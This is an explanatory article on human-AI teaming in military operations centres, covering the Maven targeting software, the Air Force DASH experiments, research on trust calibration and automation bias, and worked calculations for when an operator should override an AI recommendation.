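# Human-AI teaming in tactical operations centres: calibrated trust and the operator's ability to override AI recommendations

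## What does AI recommend in a tactical operations centre, and who decides?

A tactical operations centre is the place from which a unit's staff track a current operation and direct its forces. It can be a tent beside a brigade's vehicles, the combat information centre of a warship or the cabin of a radar aircraft. Staff increasingly work with decision-support systems, software that analyses a situation and recommends which drone to move, which crew to send, which weapon to use against which target, and in what order. The operator is the person who receives the recommendation and has authority to act on it or pass it on. They can accept, change or reject it, sometimes with only seconds to choose.

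Researchers call the arrangement human-AI teaming. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines such a team as one or more people and one or more AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that calling AI a teammate may mislead users about what the software can do. He prefers terms such as "supertools", which make clear that the software serves the user. The National Academies committee kept the word "team" because the people and software depend on each other's work. It said that team members need not have equal authority, and it reported general agreement in the field that the human should be in charge.

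### Inside the operations centre

In a US Army headquarters, the battle captain, the officer who runs the room during a shift, sits where they can see the map and hear the radios. An intelligence officer keeps track of the enemy, a fires officer handles artillery and requests for air strikes, and others look after aircraft, supplies and communications. Larger headquarters add a legal adviser. On a US warship, a tactical action officer directs the ship's fighting on the captain's behalf, with specialists who watch for aircraft, surface vessels and submarines. On a radar aircraft, surveillance operators identify the tracks and air battle managers direct fighters towards them. The screens show much the same things everywhere: a shared map of friendly and enemy positions (the common operational picture), live video, text chat and a log of events.

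Several people handle a report before it leads to an order. Say a patrol radios that it has seen three vehicles at a crossroads. A radio operator logs the time and place, and someone marks the sighting on the map. The intelligence officer compares it with what other sources have shown in the area, and the battle captain decides whether it matters enough to interrupt anyone. If it does, the staff work out which forces could respond and what each would have to stop doing. They then present one or more courses of action (plans for which forces do what, where and when) to the person with the authority to decide, who may be the commander or the battle captain acting under rules the commander set beforehand. The order goes out, the unit acknowledges it, and the staff watch for the result.

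Software already does some of the clerical work in this chain. The US Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with an application, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026). An Army captain quoted in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* said in November 2026 that a tool for spot reports, short messages about something just seen, had cut the work from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. His team built it for a task force that handled security at the football World Cup. At US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, a tool summarises the past 24 hours for the commander in about 15 seconds, a job that used to take four or five people hours. That figure comes from an interview with one official, relayed in The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war,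 official says*, and has no independent confirmation. A wrong summary can mislead a commander, but unlike a recommendation about who should go where, it does not propose a movement.

### One recommendation, from sensor to order

The best-documented public example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, the US military's main software platform for intelligence and targeting. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), sets out the steps, and an invented case shows how they fit together.

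A surveillance drone films a truck under some trees. A computer-vision model, software trained on example images to recognise objects, detects the truck and marks it on the user's screen with a yellow box labelled "rocket launcher". An analyst confirms or corrects the label. The operator then selects the truck as a target, and a second algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft and weapons that could strike it, so the operator can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. This function is called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. The U.S. Air Force, which has tested similar software in experiments named DASH, calls the job "match effectors".

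The first option on the list is an armed drone that is watching a road twelve kilometres away. Using it to strike the launcher would leave the road unwatched by that drone, so the operator is deciding on a reassignment as well as a weapon. The operator can accept the proposal, which sends the order, change it, for instance by picking the second-ranked artillery battery, or reject it and leave the drone where it is. The operator may have good reason to reject it if a patrol is due to cross the road in fifteen minutes and its leader has radioed for cover. If nobody has entered that request in a system that feeds the ranking, the drone appears on the list as free.

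The operator has to make these decisions within a decision window, the time between a recommendation's arrival and the last moment the operator can still change the outcome. If the launcher will drive off in five minutes and the drone needs four to reach it, the operator has one minute to remember the patrol. A high volume of recommendations leaves even less time for each. According to Sandboxx, Maven proposes up to 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, one person reviewing them all would have 3.6 seconds per target, and twenty people dividing the work would have 72 seconds.

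### Four jobs that software can do

The software in the example did several jobs, which the single label "the AI" obscures. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by the engineering psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens and the engineer Thomas Sheridan, separates four such jobs and points out that designers can automate each to a different degree.

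| Job | With little automation | With much automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | An analyst steers the camera and watches the video | Software steers the sensors and chooses what to show |
| Analysing it | An analyst identifies the vehicle | A model labels the vehicle and predicts its route |
| Recommending | Staff work out who could respond | Software ranks the options, or offers only one |
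| Acting | The operator radios the order | Software sends the order or fires |

They used a ten-level scale for the choice of action. At the lowest level the person gets no help. Further up, the computer narrows the options to a few, then suggests a single one. At level five it carries out its suggestion if the person approves (consent mode), and at level six it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time (veto mode). Above that it acts first and informs the person afterwards, if at all. Their military example was THAAD, a US system for shooting down ballistic missiles, in which the first three jobs were highly automated but a person controlled the launch. Maven, in its public demonstrations, works similarly. It automates much of the finding and labelling and produces a ranked list, and the user gives the strike order.

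The three were more cautious about automating decisions than about automating the collection and display of information, especially when the situation is uncertain and a mistake could do serious harm. Their division of the work also shows how a human check can miss an error. The system may rank the weapons correctly but have mistaken a milk lorry for a target when it identified the truck under the trees. An operator who checks only the ranking will approve the strike, because the error occurred two jobs earlier.

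### Trust, reliance and override

In this field, trust means the operator's belief about how well the system will perform, and reliance means what the operator does with a recommendation. The two often go together, but an operator who has serious doubts and only eight seconds left may accept a recommendation anyway, and one who thinks highly of the software may still check everything because the commander insists on it. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of what operators did.

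An operator's trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability in current conditions. If a detection model is right nine times in ten over open desert and six times in ten over forest, an operator who trusts it equally in both places trusts it too much or too little in at least one of them, even if that trust matches the model's average accuracy.

Automation bias means following a system's wrong advice, or failing to act because it gave no warning. An operator shows this bias by striking the milk lorry because of its label, or by overlooking a real launcher because no yellow box appeared. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a system's correct advice in favour of one's own worse judgement, often after seeing the software make a mistake.

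Overriding means rejecting, changing, delaying or stopping what the system recommends or has begun. People who have the right to override may not use it. Siegel, writing for the trade site Warrior Maven, cites former Pentagon legal adviser Eric Jensen, who thinks people may hesitate to override a machine because they doubt that their own facts are better than the machine's.

### Rules, classifiers and agents

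Operators have to watch for different errors depending on the kind of software behind the recommendation. Older systems follow rules that people wrote. For example, the crew of a US warship with the Aegis combat system can set conditions such as speed, height and heading that make the system flag a track as a threat. These systems make mistakes when they receive bad data or meet a situation that the rule writers did not foresee. But the same inputs produce the same answer, and an engineer can find the rule that caused the error afterwards.

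A machine-learning classifier, such as the model that labelled the truck, relies on statistical patterns learned from labelled images, not a written rule for what a launcher looks like. It tends to fail on images unlike those it learned from, such as images with snow, an odd camera angle, a new paint scheme or a decoy. It can also attach a high confidence score to a wrong label. Testers can measure its error rate, but that rate holds only for conditions like those of the test.

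Language models, which generate text, can also produce false statements in fluent, plausible prose. An agent is software that carries out tasks for a user, such as running a scheduled search, and now usually has a language model at its core. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, explain why agents are harder to test. An agent works in a series of steps, using the output of each as the input for the next, and chooses which sources to consult. It also keeps a memory, so the agent in use this week differs from the one testers examined last week, even if nobody has updated it.

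In the case of the truck, an agent might search old reports, find one that mentions a launcher near the same trees, count it as a second source and write that two sources confirm the target. The operator reads only the final paragraph, but the mistake was made several steps earlier. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that they rest on eight assumptions, including that behaviour is repeatable and that evidence stays current. They argue that the properties of agents weaken all eight. Their analysis concerns methods and does not estimate how often agents fail in the field.

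### What US forces use in late 2026

Maven contains both classifiers and language models, and agents are being added. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. CSIS reports that Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, after the start of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. In March the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a programme of record, with its own budget line, by the end of September (DefenseScoop, *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, 2026). A Marine Corps licence that took effect on 1 October opened the system to all the service's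 commands, including the reserves. Terrill notes that only specific commands could use it before then, and only on one secret network.

Officials describe the results in terms of speed and volume. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting cell of roughly 20 people at the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS also says Maven speeds up targeting without loss of rigour or judgement, but its evidence is about speed. Alongside these figures, officials gave no count of wrong recommendations or of the times an operator rejected one.

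Official policy also favours speed. The Department of War (2026), as the US Defense Department now calls itself, issued an AI strategy on 9 January in which Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He told officials to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and to measure seven "pace-setting projects" by speed of deployment and operational cycle time. He also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release.

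That last demand affects trust. As Richard and colleagues observe, operators can calibrate their reliance only against a defined baseline of performance, and a new model can shift that baseline while the screen looks the same. Maven may also change models for other reasons. Its language functions ran on Anthropic's model Claude until a contract dispute in 2026 led the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and require its vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. CSIS could not establish which model would replace it.

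Agent Network is the pace-setting project closest to the operations centre. The strategy defines its scope as battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. The Department of War launched it in June 2026 with Pacific, Southern and European Commands, using software from Palantir and a newer firm, Lumbra. According to the department's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". In the announcement, the department also promises rigorous testing and oversight, which is in tension with the January instruction about blockers.

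### Who decides

Officially, a person decides. The Department of War states that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Pentagon directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, requires designs that leave room for human judgement over the use of force. But the boundary between the AI's role and the human's could move without any announcement. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that Maven, once a programme of record, could in theory become a platform on which staff do the targeting itself, instead of one that generates targets for people to review.

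A person's approval also doesn't settle who is in control. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses made this point to Congress in September 2026. A NATO working group, whose conclusions the National Academies committee adopted in its discussion of control, offers a more exact standard. According to the group, meaningful control requires freedom to choose, the ability to affect what the system does, time to engage with it, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict how the system will behave. The operator with the drone and the patrol has the first two by regulation. The other three depend on the minute available, on whether anyone entered the patrol's request, and on how well the operator knows the way the software usually behaves.

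Richard and colleagues argue that when AI agents delegate work to other agents, the operator understands less about what the system is doing and has less time to intervene, so an operator's presence is not enough to show that there is oversight. Their assessment does not cover how to demonstrate oversight, because the evidence has to come from studies of people working with the software.

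## Do people and AI together decide better than either alone?

Since April 2025, the US Air Force has run studies in Las Vegas of people working with decision-support software, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). During a two-week sprint, software companies and a team of military programmers build prototype tools, and air battle managers test them in a simulated battle. Most public information about the results comes from press releases and interviews with the officers in charge. These accounts omit the number of crews and how the judges decided whether an answer was valid.

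To test whether people and software decide better together than either does alone, an experimenter must score people alone, the software alone, and people using the software on the same problems. The Air Force has published some of these scores for its 2025 experiments, but not all three on the same measure of quality.

### DASH-1: what to do about a target

In DASH-1, in April 2025, crews had to work out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable in response to something they had found. The action could be an attack, a rescue or a delivery of supplies. According to an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), four companies and one military team built tools for US and Canadian battle managers. The battle managers worked through one scenario with their existing tools, then a similar but not identical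 one with the new software.

Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the programme at the time, said the crews' average decision time fell seven-fold when they had the tools. He also said the software responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* attributes the doubling to people using the tools, whereas Cannon attributed it to the software.

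Every crew did the run without tools first, so some of the gain in speed may have come from practice. Experimenters usually control for this by having half the crews start with the tools. Neither account mentions any crews that did.

### DASH-2: which weapon for which target

DASH-2 followed in July 2025 and covered "match effectors", the job Maven's recommender did in the truck example. Six companies and a military team built software that ranked the weapons available against a target. The choices included Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber operations, which air battle managers seldom handle. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, one sergeant said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems, but now thought of options he would have missed.

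The software generated 10 courses of action in about eight seconds, while the operators took 16 minutes to generate three, according to Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team behind the experiments. But he told The War Zone, in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave the example of a plan that assigned a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target without accounting for cloud and bad weather. Cloud can hide a target from such a sensor, and an operator who checked only the plan's range, fuel and timing would miss the problem.

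Other officials gave different figures. Colonel John Ohlund, who took over the programme from Cannon, said the software was 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions. General Claude's figures work out to 120 times faster and about three times as many solutions. An airman who took part remembered a baseline of about 10 minutes, not 16. The officials may have been describing different tools or different stages of the work, but nobody has explained the discrepancy. We can safely conclude that the software was much faster and offered more options, but we can't tell by how much.

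The evidence on quality is weaker. Ohlund said that the software made errors at about the same rate as people. He added that one change to a company's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from about 70 per cent to more than 90, but the higher figure is an estimate, not a test result. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 per cent of a list of 300 were valid, 90 options would still be invalid, and the crew may not have time to review them.

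The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* says that the final demonstrations compared people alone with people using the software, on speed, quantity and quality. That was the right comparison for a study of teaming, but the released figures mostly describe the software's output. They do not show how often battle managers caught or missed a plan like the one with the infrared weapon.

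### DASH-3: whole courses of action

In September 2025, the Air Force gave battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain a broader task. They had to produce complete courses of action, including routes, refuelling, surveillance and protection from enemy air defences. Some problems were standard, such as planning an air strike or redirecting aircraft whose base was damaged. In others, the crew had to protect a disabled, drifting Navy ship or investigate a strange electromagnetic signal.

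Ohlund and the official account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, report that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 per cent of which were valid. The software tools took less than a minute, and the best of them achieved 97 per cent. The conditions of the test don't support the conclusion that AI plans twice as well as trained officers in a fraction of the time.

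Ohlund explained many of the reasons in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the crews' normal training, gave the crews one hour and kept them under pressure. Most participants knew air operations, not space or cyber. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also had to use unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and weapons data, which are classified. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, including tables of missile and jammer performance. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered what they had read, but the software, which had the same documents, did not.

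Developers at the company that scored 97 per cent had also standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form their tool could use. The score therefore partly reflects the work of people who knew beforehand which documents mattered. In an operations centre, much of the important information arrives during the battle, like the patrol's radio request for cover.

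Another problem is that the Air Force compared the crews with the best of six companies' tools and didn't release the other tools' scores. The highest of several scores is usually partly due to luck. Suppose that six equally good tools each have a 90 per cent chance of getting each plan right, and each produces 30 plans. The best of the six scores will average about 96 per cent. That much luck can't explain the gap between 97 and 48, but the winning tool would probably do somewhat worse for a unit that bought it than it did in the test.

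The experiment also didn't settle the problem with clouds. The simulator could not fully represent weather, so staff announced effects such as airfield closures and delays themselves. Henley quotes Ohlund as saying that his team saw no hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce. But a plan can ignore cloud cover without containing a false statement, so the absence of hallucinations doesn't rule out that kind of error.

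DASH-3 gives some evidence that software with well-prepared data can handle an unfamiliar problem better than people who have just read about it. That ability is useful because wars also produce unfamiliar problems. But the published comparison is between software alone and people alone, with no score for a crew that used the winning tool. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some outputs "80% solutions" that gave the crew a good starting point, and said this increased her trust in the system. Her remark suggests that people improved the plans, but we can't tell from it how many bad ones they caught.

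### The experiments of 2026

In May 2026, the Air Force combined the three tasks in an experiment called MASH, with Space Force personnel among the operators. One tool recommended possible actions, another matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and a third built the full course of action. Each tool came from a different team. If each were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, and nobody corrected errors between steps, the final plan would be right only about 73% of the time.

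In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that one tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they could do five or six in that time. The article also reports a marked rise in the number and quality of plans in the second week. By then the developers had improved the software, but the crews had also had a week's practice. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that the analysis was continuing and that "initial trends" matched the earlier results on speed.

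Another DASH followed in July. A U.S. Air Force photo caption describes its task as recommending actions against targets and generating courses of action. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that a member of the Space Force led a mixed crew through runs with and without the companies' tools, and that the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. This design could have measured team performance. The researchers said their data showed how good software can free up an operator's attention, but the account gives no figures for speed or accuracy.

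The published results can be sorted by what they measured:

| Experiment | People using the software | Software alone |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | Decision time fell seven-fold | Three times as many valid solutions as people; similar error rate |
| DASH-2 | Faster, by a participant's account; no figure for quality | 8 seconds against 16 minutes; 10 options against 3; similar error rate |
| DASH-3 | No figure | Best tool 97% valid, against 48% for people |
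| MASH, May 2026 | Five or six taskings in the time of one, by a participant's estimate | No figure |
| DASH, July 2026 | No figure | No figure |

### What happens in controlled experiments

Researchers outside the military have often measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined their results in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2024), a meta-analysis, or statistical summary of many studies. They started with 5,126 papers and found 74 that reported all three measures. These papers described 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 and yielded 370 comparisons.

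Human-AI teams did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The study measured these differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores) and corrects for small samples. Teams scored 0.64 above people alone and 0.23 below the better member. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the second difference was −0.39 to −0.07, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance.

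The type of task made a difference. When people chose from a fixed set of options, as an operator does with a ranked list of weapons, teams scored 0.27 below their better member. When people created something, such as a text or an image, teams scored 0.19 above their better member. That gain came from only 34 comparisons and was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

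Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. Teams beat people alone by 0.46 where people outperformed the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI where it was the better of the two. One set of experiments in the sample shows both patterns with the same design, and with software that was right 73 per cent of the time in each task. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the software, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the software, which was better than either people or software alone.

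Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when the software is wrong. This fits the two examples, but the meta-analysis did not test it directly.

These findings may not carry over to an operations centre. The participants included doctors, students and people recruited online, and results varied so widely between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any one system. The analysis also left out tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone. But in more than 95 per cent of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, which is also how the US military says its targeting software works.

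Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (*AutoAnalysis*, October 2026) later analysed generative AI, such as language models, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier study. Teams scored 0.53 above people alone. Only 171 comparisons also measured the AI alone, and in these, teams still scored 0.35 below the better of the person or the AI alone, even though the software was more capable.

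The 2026 study also found that teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The earlier study had found only three experiments that fixed such a division in advance, too few to draw a conclusion. The 2026 study describes its finding as exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways. It also used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Errors may therefore remain, although the agreement with the earlier study makes the main result more credible.

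Both analyses average what people did in the experiments, but people can improve. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the 2024 study, argues that researchers should design experiments around how people learn to work with AI, and test that learning. An operator who finds out afterwards which recommendations were wrong could learn when to reject later ones.

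### When a team beats its better member

A simple calculation shows what an operator has to do for the team to come out ahead. Suppose that a battle manager and a decision-support system each answer the same 100 problems, and that every answer is either right or wrong. The software gets 80 right and the battle manager gets 60:

| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Battle manager right** | 50 | 10 |
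| **Battle manager wrong** | 30 | 10 |

The battle manager now sees the software's answer to each problem and either accepts it or substitutes their own. On the 50 problems where both are right, and the 10 where both are wrong, the choice makes no difference. On the 10 where only the battle manager is right, rejecting the software gains a point. On the 30 where only the software is right, rejecting it loses one. So:

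team's score = software's score + good rejections − bad rejections

If a battle manager rejects the software's answer on 5 of those 10 problems and 3 of those 30, the team scores 82, better than either alone. A more suspicious battle manager might reject it on 8 of the 10 and 9 of the 30, catching more of the software's mistakes, but the team would then score 79, one point less than the software alone.

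The operator must therefore reject the software more often when it is wrong than when it is right. If the battle manager rejected it at the same rate in both groups, say by tossing a coin, the team's score would be an average of 80 and 60, and an average can't be higher than the larger of the two numbers, as Vaccaro and colleagues also point out. In this example there are three times as many chances to make a bad rejection as a good one, so the rate of good rejections has to be more than three times the rate of bad ones. The suspicious battle manager, whose rates are 80 per cent for good rejections and 30 per cent for bad ones, falls just short of this. Testers can measure how well an operator tells good recommendations from bad.

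The operator also needs a better alternative. An operator who spots that cloud will hide the target from an infrared weapon does not raise this score if the replacement plan also fails. In practice, operators can also amend a recommendation, for instance by keeping the aircraft and changing the weapon, which may solve some of the 10 problems that neither the operator nor the AI could solve alone.

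In the bird experiment, the software was wrong on 27 pictures in 100, so people must have corrected at least 17 of these errors for the team to reach 90 per cent accuracy. With the hotel reviews, people rejected more correct answers than wrong ones, which left the team four points less accurate than the software alone.

An operator can add less by this measure as the software improves. If a tool really produced 97 valid plans in 100, an operator who caught all three bad ones would gain at most three points. If the operator also rejected six good plans and wrote replacements that were valid about half the time, as the crews' plans were in DASH-3, the team would lose about three points, cancelling the gain.

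This calculation counts all errors equally, but a commander would not. An operator who rejects a good plan and sends a slower aircraft may cause a ten-minute delay, whereas a strike on the milk lorry kills its driver. The suspicious battle manager's team scored one point less than the software alone, but it stopped eight wrong recommendations. If those eight were strikes on the wrong target and the nine bad rejections only caused delays, the team made better decisions than the software despite its lower score.

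## How can you tell whether an operator trusts the AI the right amount?

To tell whether that battle manager is too suspicious, a commander needs a standard for the right amount of trust and a way to measure an operator against it. Much of the field takes its standard from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which reviews research on how people come to trust machines and one another. Trust, as Lee and See use the word, arises when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Whether that trust fits the machine depends on the trust's calibration, resolution and specificity.

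### Calibration, resolution and specificity

An operator's trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them.

Resolution is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes. The detection model is right 90 per cent of the time over desert and 60 per cent over forest. One operator expects 77 per cent over desert and 73 per cent over forest. If the model works equally often over both, the operator's expectation is right on average, but it changes by only 4 points between terrains while the model's accuracy changes by 30. A colleague expects 95 per cent over desert and 65 per cent over forest. The colleague is 5 points too optimistic over both, but will probably make better decisions because they know which labels to check.

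Specificity is how much an operator's trust depends on the part of the system and the moment in question. An operator with high functional specificity might trust Maven's figures for fuel and distance but doubt its vehicle labels. An operator with high temporal specificity trusts the labels less when fog comes in, and becomes cautious about them again after the vendor replaces the model. An operator without specificity applies a single opinion, formed over months, to the whole product in all weather.

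People usually adjust their trust slowly, so it can lag well behind a change in the system. *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a US Army Research Laboratory position paper by Marusich, Files and colleagues, reviews evidence that a person's trust at one moment strongly predicts their trust at the next, and that failures change it more than successes do. People also make smaller adjustments as they gain experience with a system of constant reliability. Most of these experiments used systems whose reliability never changed, so they are weak evidence about what happens when it does. But they give some reason to worry about operators whose software gets a new model after months with the old one.

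### Why questionnaires and behaviour disagree

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask operators about it, but their answers may predict their behaviour poorly. Lee and See point out that time pressure, effort, workload and self-confidence also affect whether people rely on automation. An operator may trust a route planner but plan by hand because entering the data would take too long. Another may trust the software only moderately but accept nearly everything it recommends because they trust their own judgement even less.

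People can also give the same trust rating for different reasons. Lee and See sort these reasons into performance (what the system has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it to do). An operator who has watched a tool succeed fifty times and one who has also studied its algorithm might both rate it six out of seven. Lee and See note that trust based on only one of these reasons can be volatile, so the tool's first failure may affect the two operators very differently.

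Questionnaire scores can even predict the opposite of what people do. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency to be complacent about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the people who scored as more complacent detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, while the others detected 18.7 per cent. Trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine, though Lee and See say this explanation needs more research.

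Researchers can avoid these problems by recording what people do, but those records can also mislead. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on people's use of AI advice. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they changed their answer after seeing its advice. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right. Agreement also includes cases where the person would have made the same choice without the AI. The participants were novices in 20 of the experiments, so the review offers little evidence about how these measures work with trained staff.

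### Two operators who accept 80 recommendations

Suppose that a decision-support system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Two operators each see all 100:

| | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operator A** | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 80 |
| **Operator B** | 76 of 80 (95%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 80 |

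The agreement rate, which is the share of recommendations an operator accepts, can't measure calibration. Operators A and B both accept 80 of 100 recommendations from a system that is right 80 per cent of the time. Operator A accepts wrong advice as readily as right advice and could have done as well by choosing at random. Operator B rejects 16 of the 20 wrong recommendations and only four of the 80 right ones. An operator who accepted all 20 wrong recommendations and 60 right ones would also have an agreement rate of 80 per cent, as would one who made no mistakes.

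Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people separate a signal from noise, provides a measure that does distinguish the two operators. Its usual symbol is d′, pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. For operator B, z(0.95) is 1.64 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so d′ is about 2.5. For operator A, the two terms are equal, so d′ is 0.

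The theory assumes that the operator forms an impression of how sound each recommendation is and accepts those that seem sounder than some cut-off. Right recommendations seem sounder on average, but impressions vary, and those of right and wrong recommendations form two bell curves of equal width. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the operator can't tell right advice from wrong. When it is 2.5, they overlap so little that an operator with a cut-off halfway between their centres would judge about 89 per cent of recommendations correctly.

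An operator can move the cut-off without changing how well they tell right advice from wrong. If operator B became more cautious and raised it by half a standard deviation, they would accept about 87 per cent of the right advice and 9 per cent of the wrong. Their agreement rate would drop from 80 to about 72 per cent, but d′ would still be 2.5. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues for reporting the cut-off as well as d′, because two designs can lead to equal accuracy even when their users require different amounts of evidence.

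The estimate of d′ is imprecise when the AI has made few mistakes. Operator B accepted 4 of 20 wrong recommendations, but their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 44 per cent, which would put d′ between about 1.8 and 3.2. If they had caught all 20, the formula would have given an infinite d′. Researchers can avoid this by adding half a case to each count and one case to each total, as *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does. With this correction, operator B's d′ is 2.4.

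### When to override

An operator with a high d′ can still put the cut-off in the wrong place, because the best place depends on how often the software is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Let *p* be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, given everything the operator knows. Let C1 be the cost of rejecting right advice, such as a delay, and C2 the cost of following wrong advice, such as a strike on the milk lorry. An operator who rejects the recommendation pays C1 if it was right, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C1. An operator who accepts it pays C2 if it was wrong, so the expected cost is *p* × C2. Overriding is cheaper when

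*p* × C2 > (1 − *p*) × C1

which rearranges to

*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2)

Suppose that the software has labelled a vehicle as a rocket launcher, and that 10 per cent of such labels are wrong. A ground sensor then sends a report that contradicts the label. Suppose also that such reports arrive in half of the cases where the software is wrong and a tenth of those where it is right. In 1,000 cases, the software would be wrong in 100 and right in 900, so contradicting reports would arrive in 50 of the wrong cases and 90 of the right ones. The software would therefore be wrong in 50 of the 140 cases with a contradicting report, or 36 per cent.

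If following wrong advice is four times as harmful as rejecting right advice, the operator should override when the chance of error exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent. The operator should therefore have accepted the label before the report, when the chance of error was 10 per cent, and should override it now. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the threshold would be 50 per cent and the operator should still accept the label. Overriding becomes the better choice once following wrong advice is 1.8 times as harmful as rejecting right advice.

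In this case the software is still probably right. An operator who follows the rule will override it, and 64 out of 100 such overrides will turn out to have been unnecessary. A commander who reviewed only the outcomes would count most of these overrides as mistakes and might discourage operators from making them.

Intuition can also mislead the operator. An operator who hears "five times more likely" and forgets that the software is usually right would put the chance of error at five in six, or 83 per cent. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) examines how it interacts with an AI's own skewed errors.

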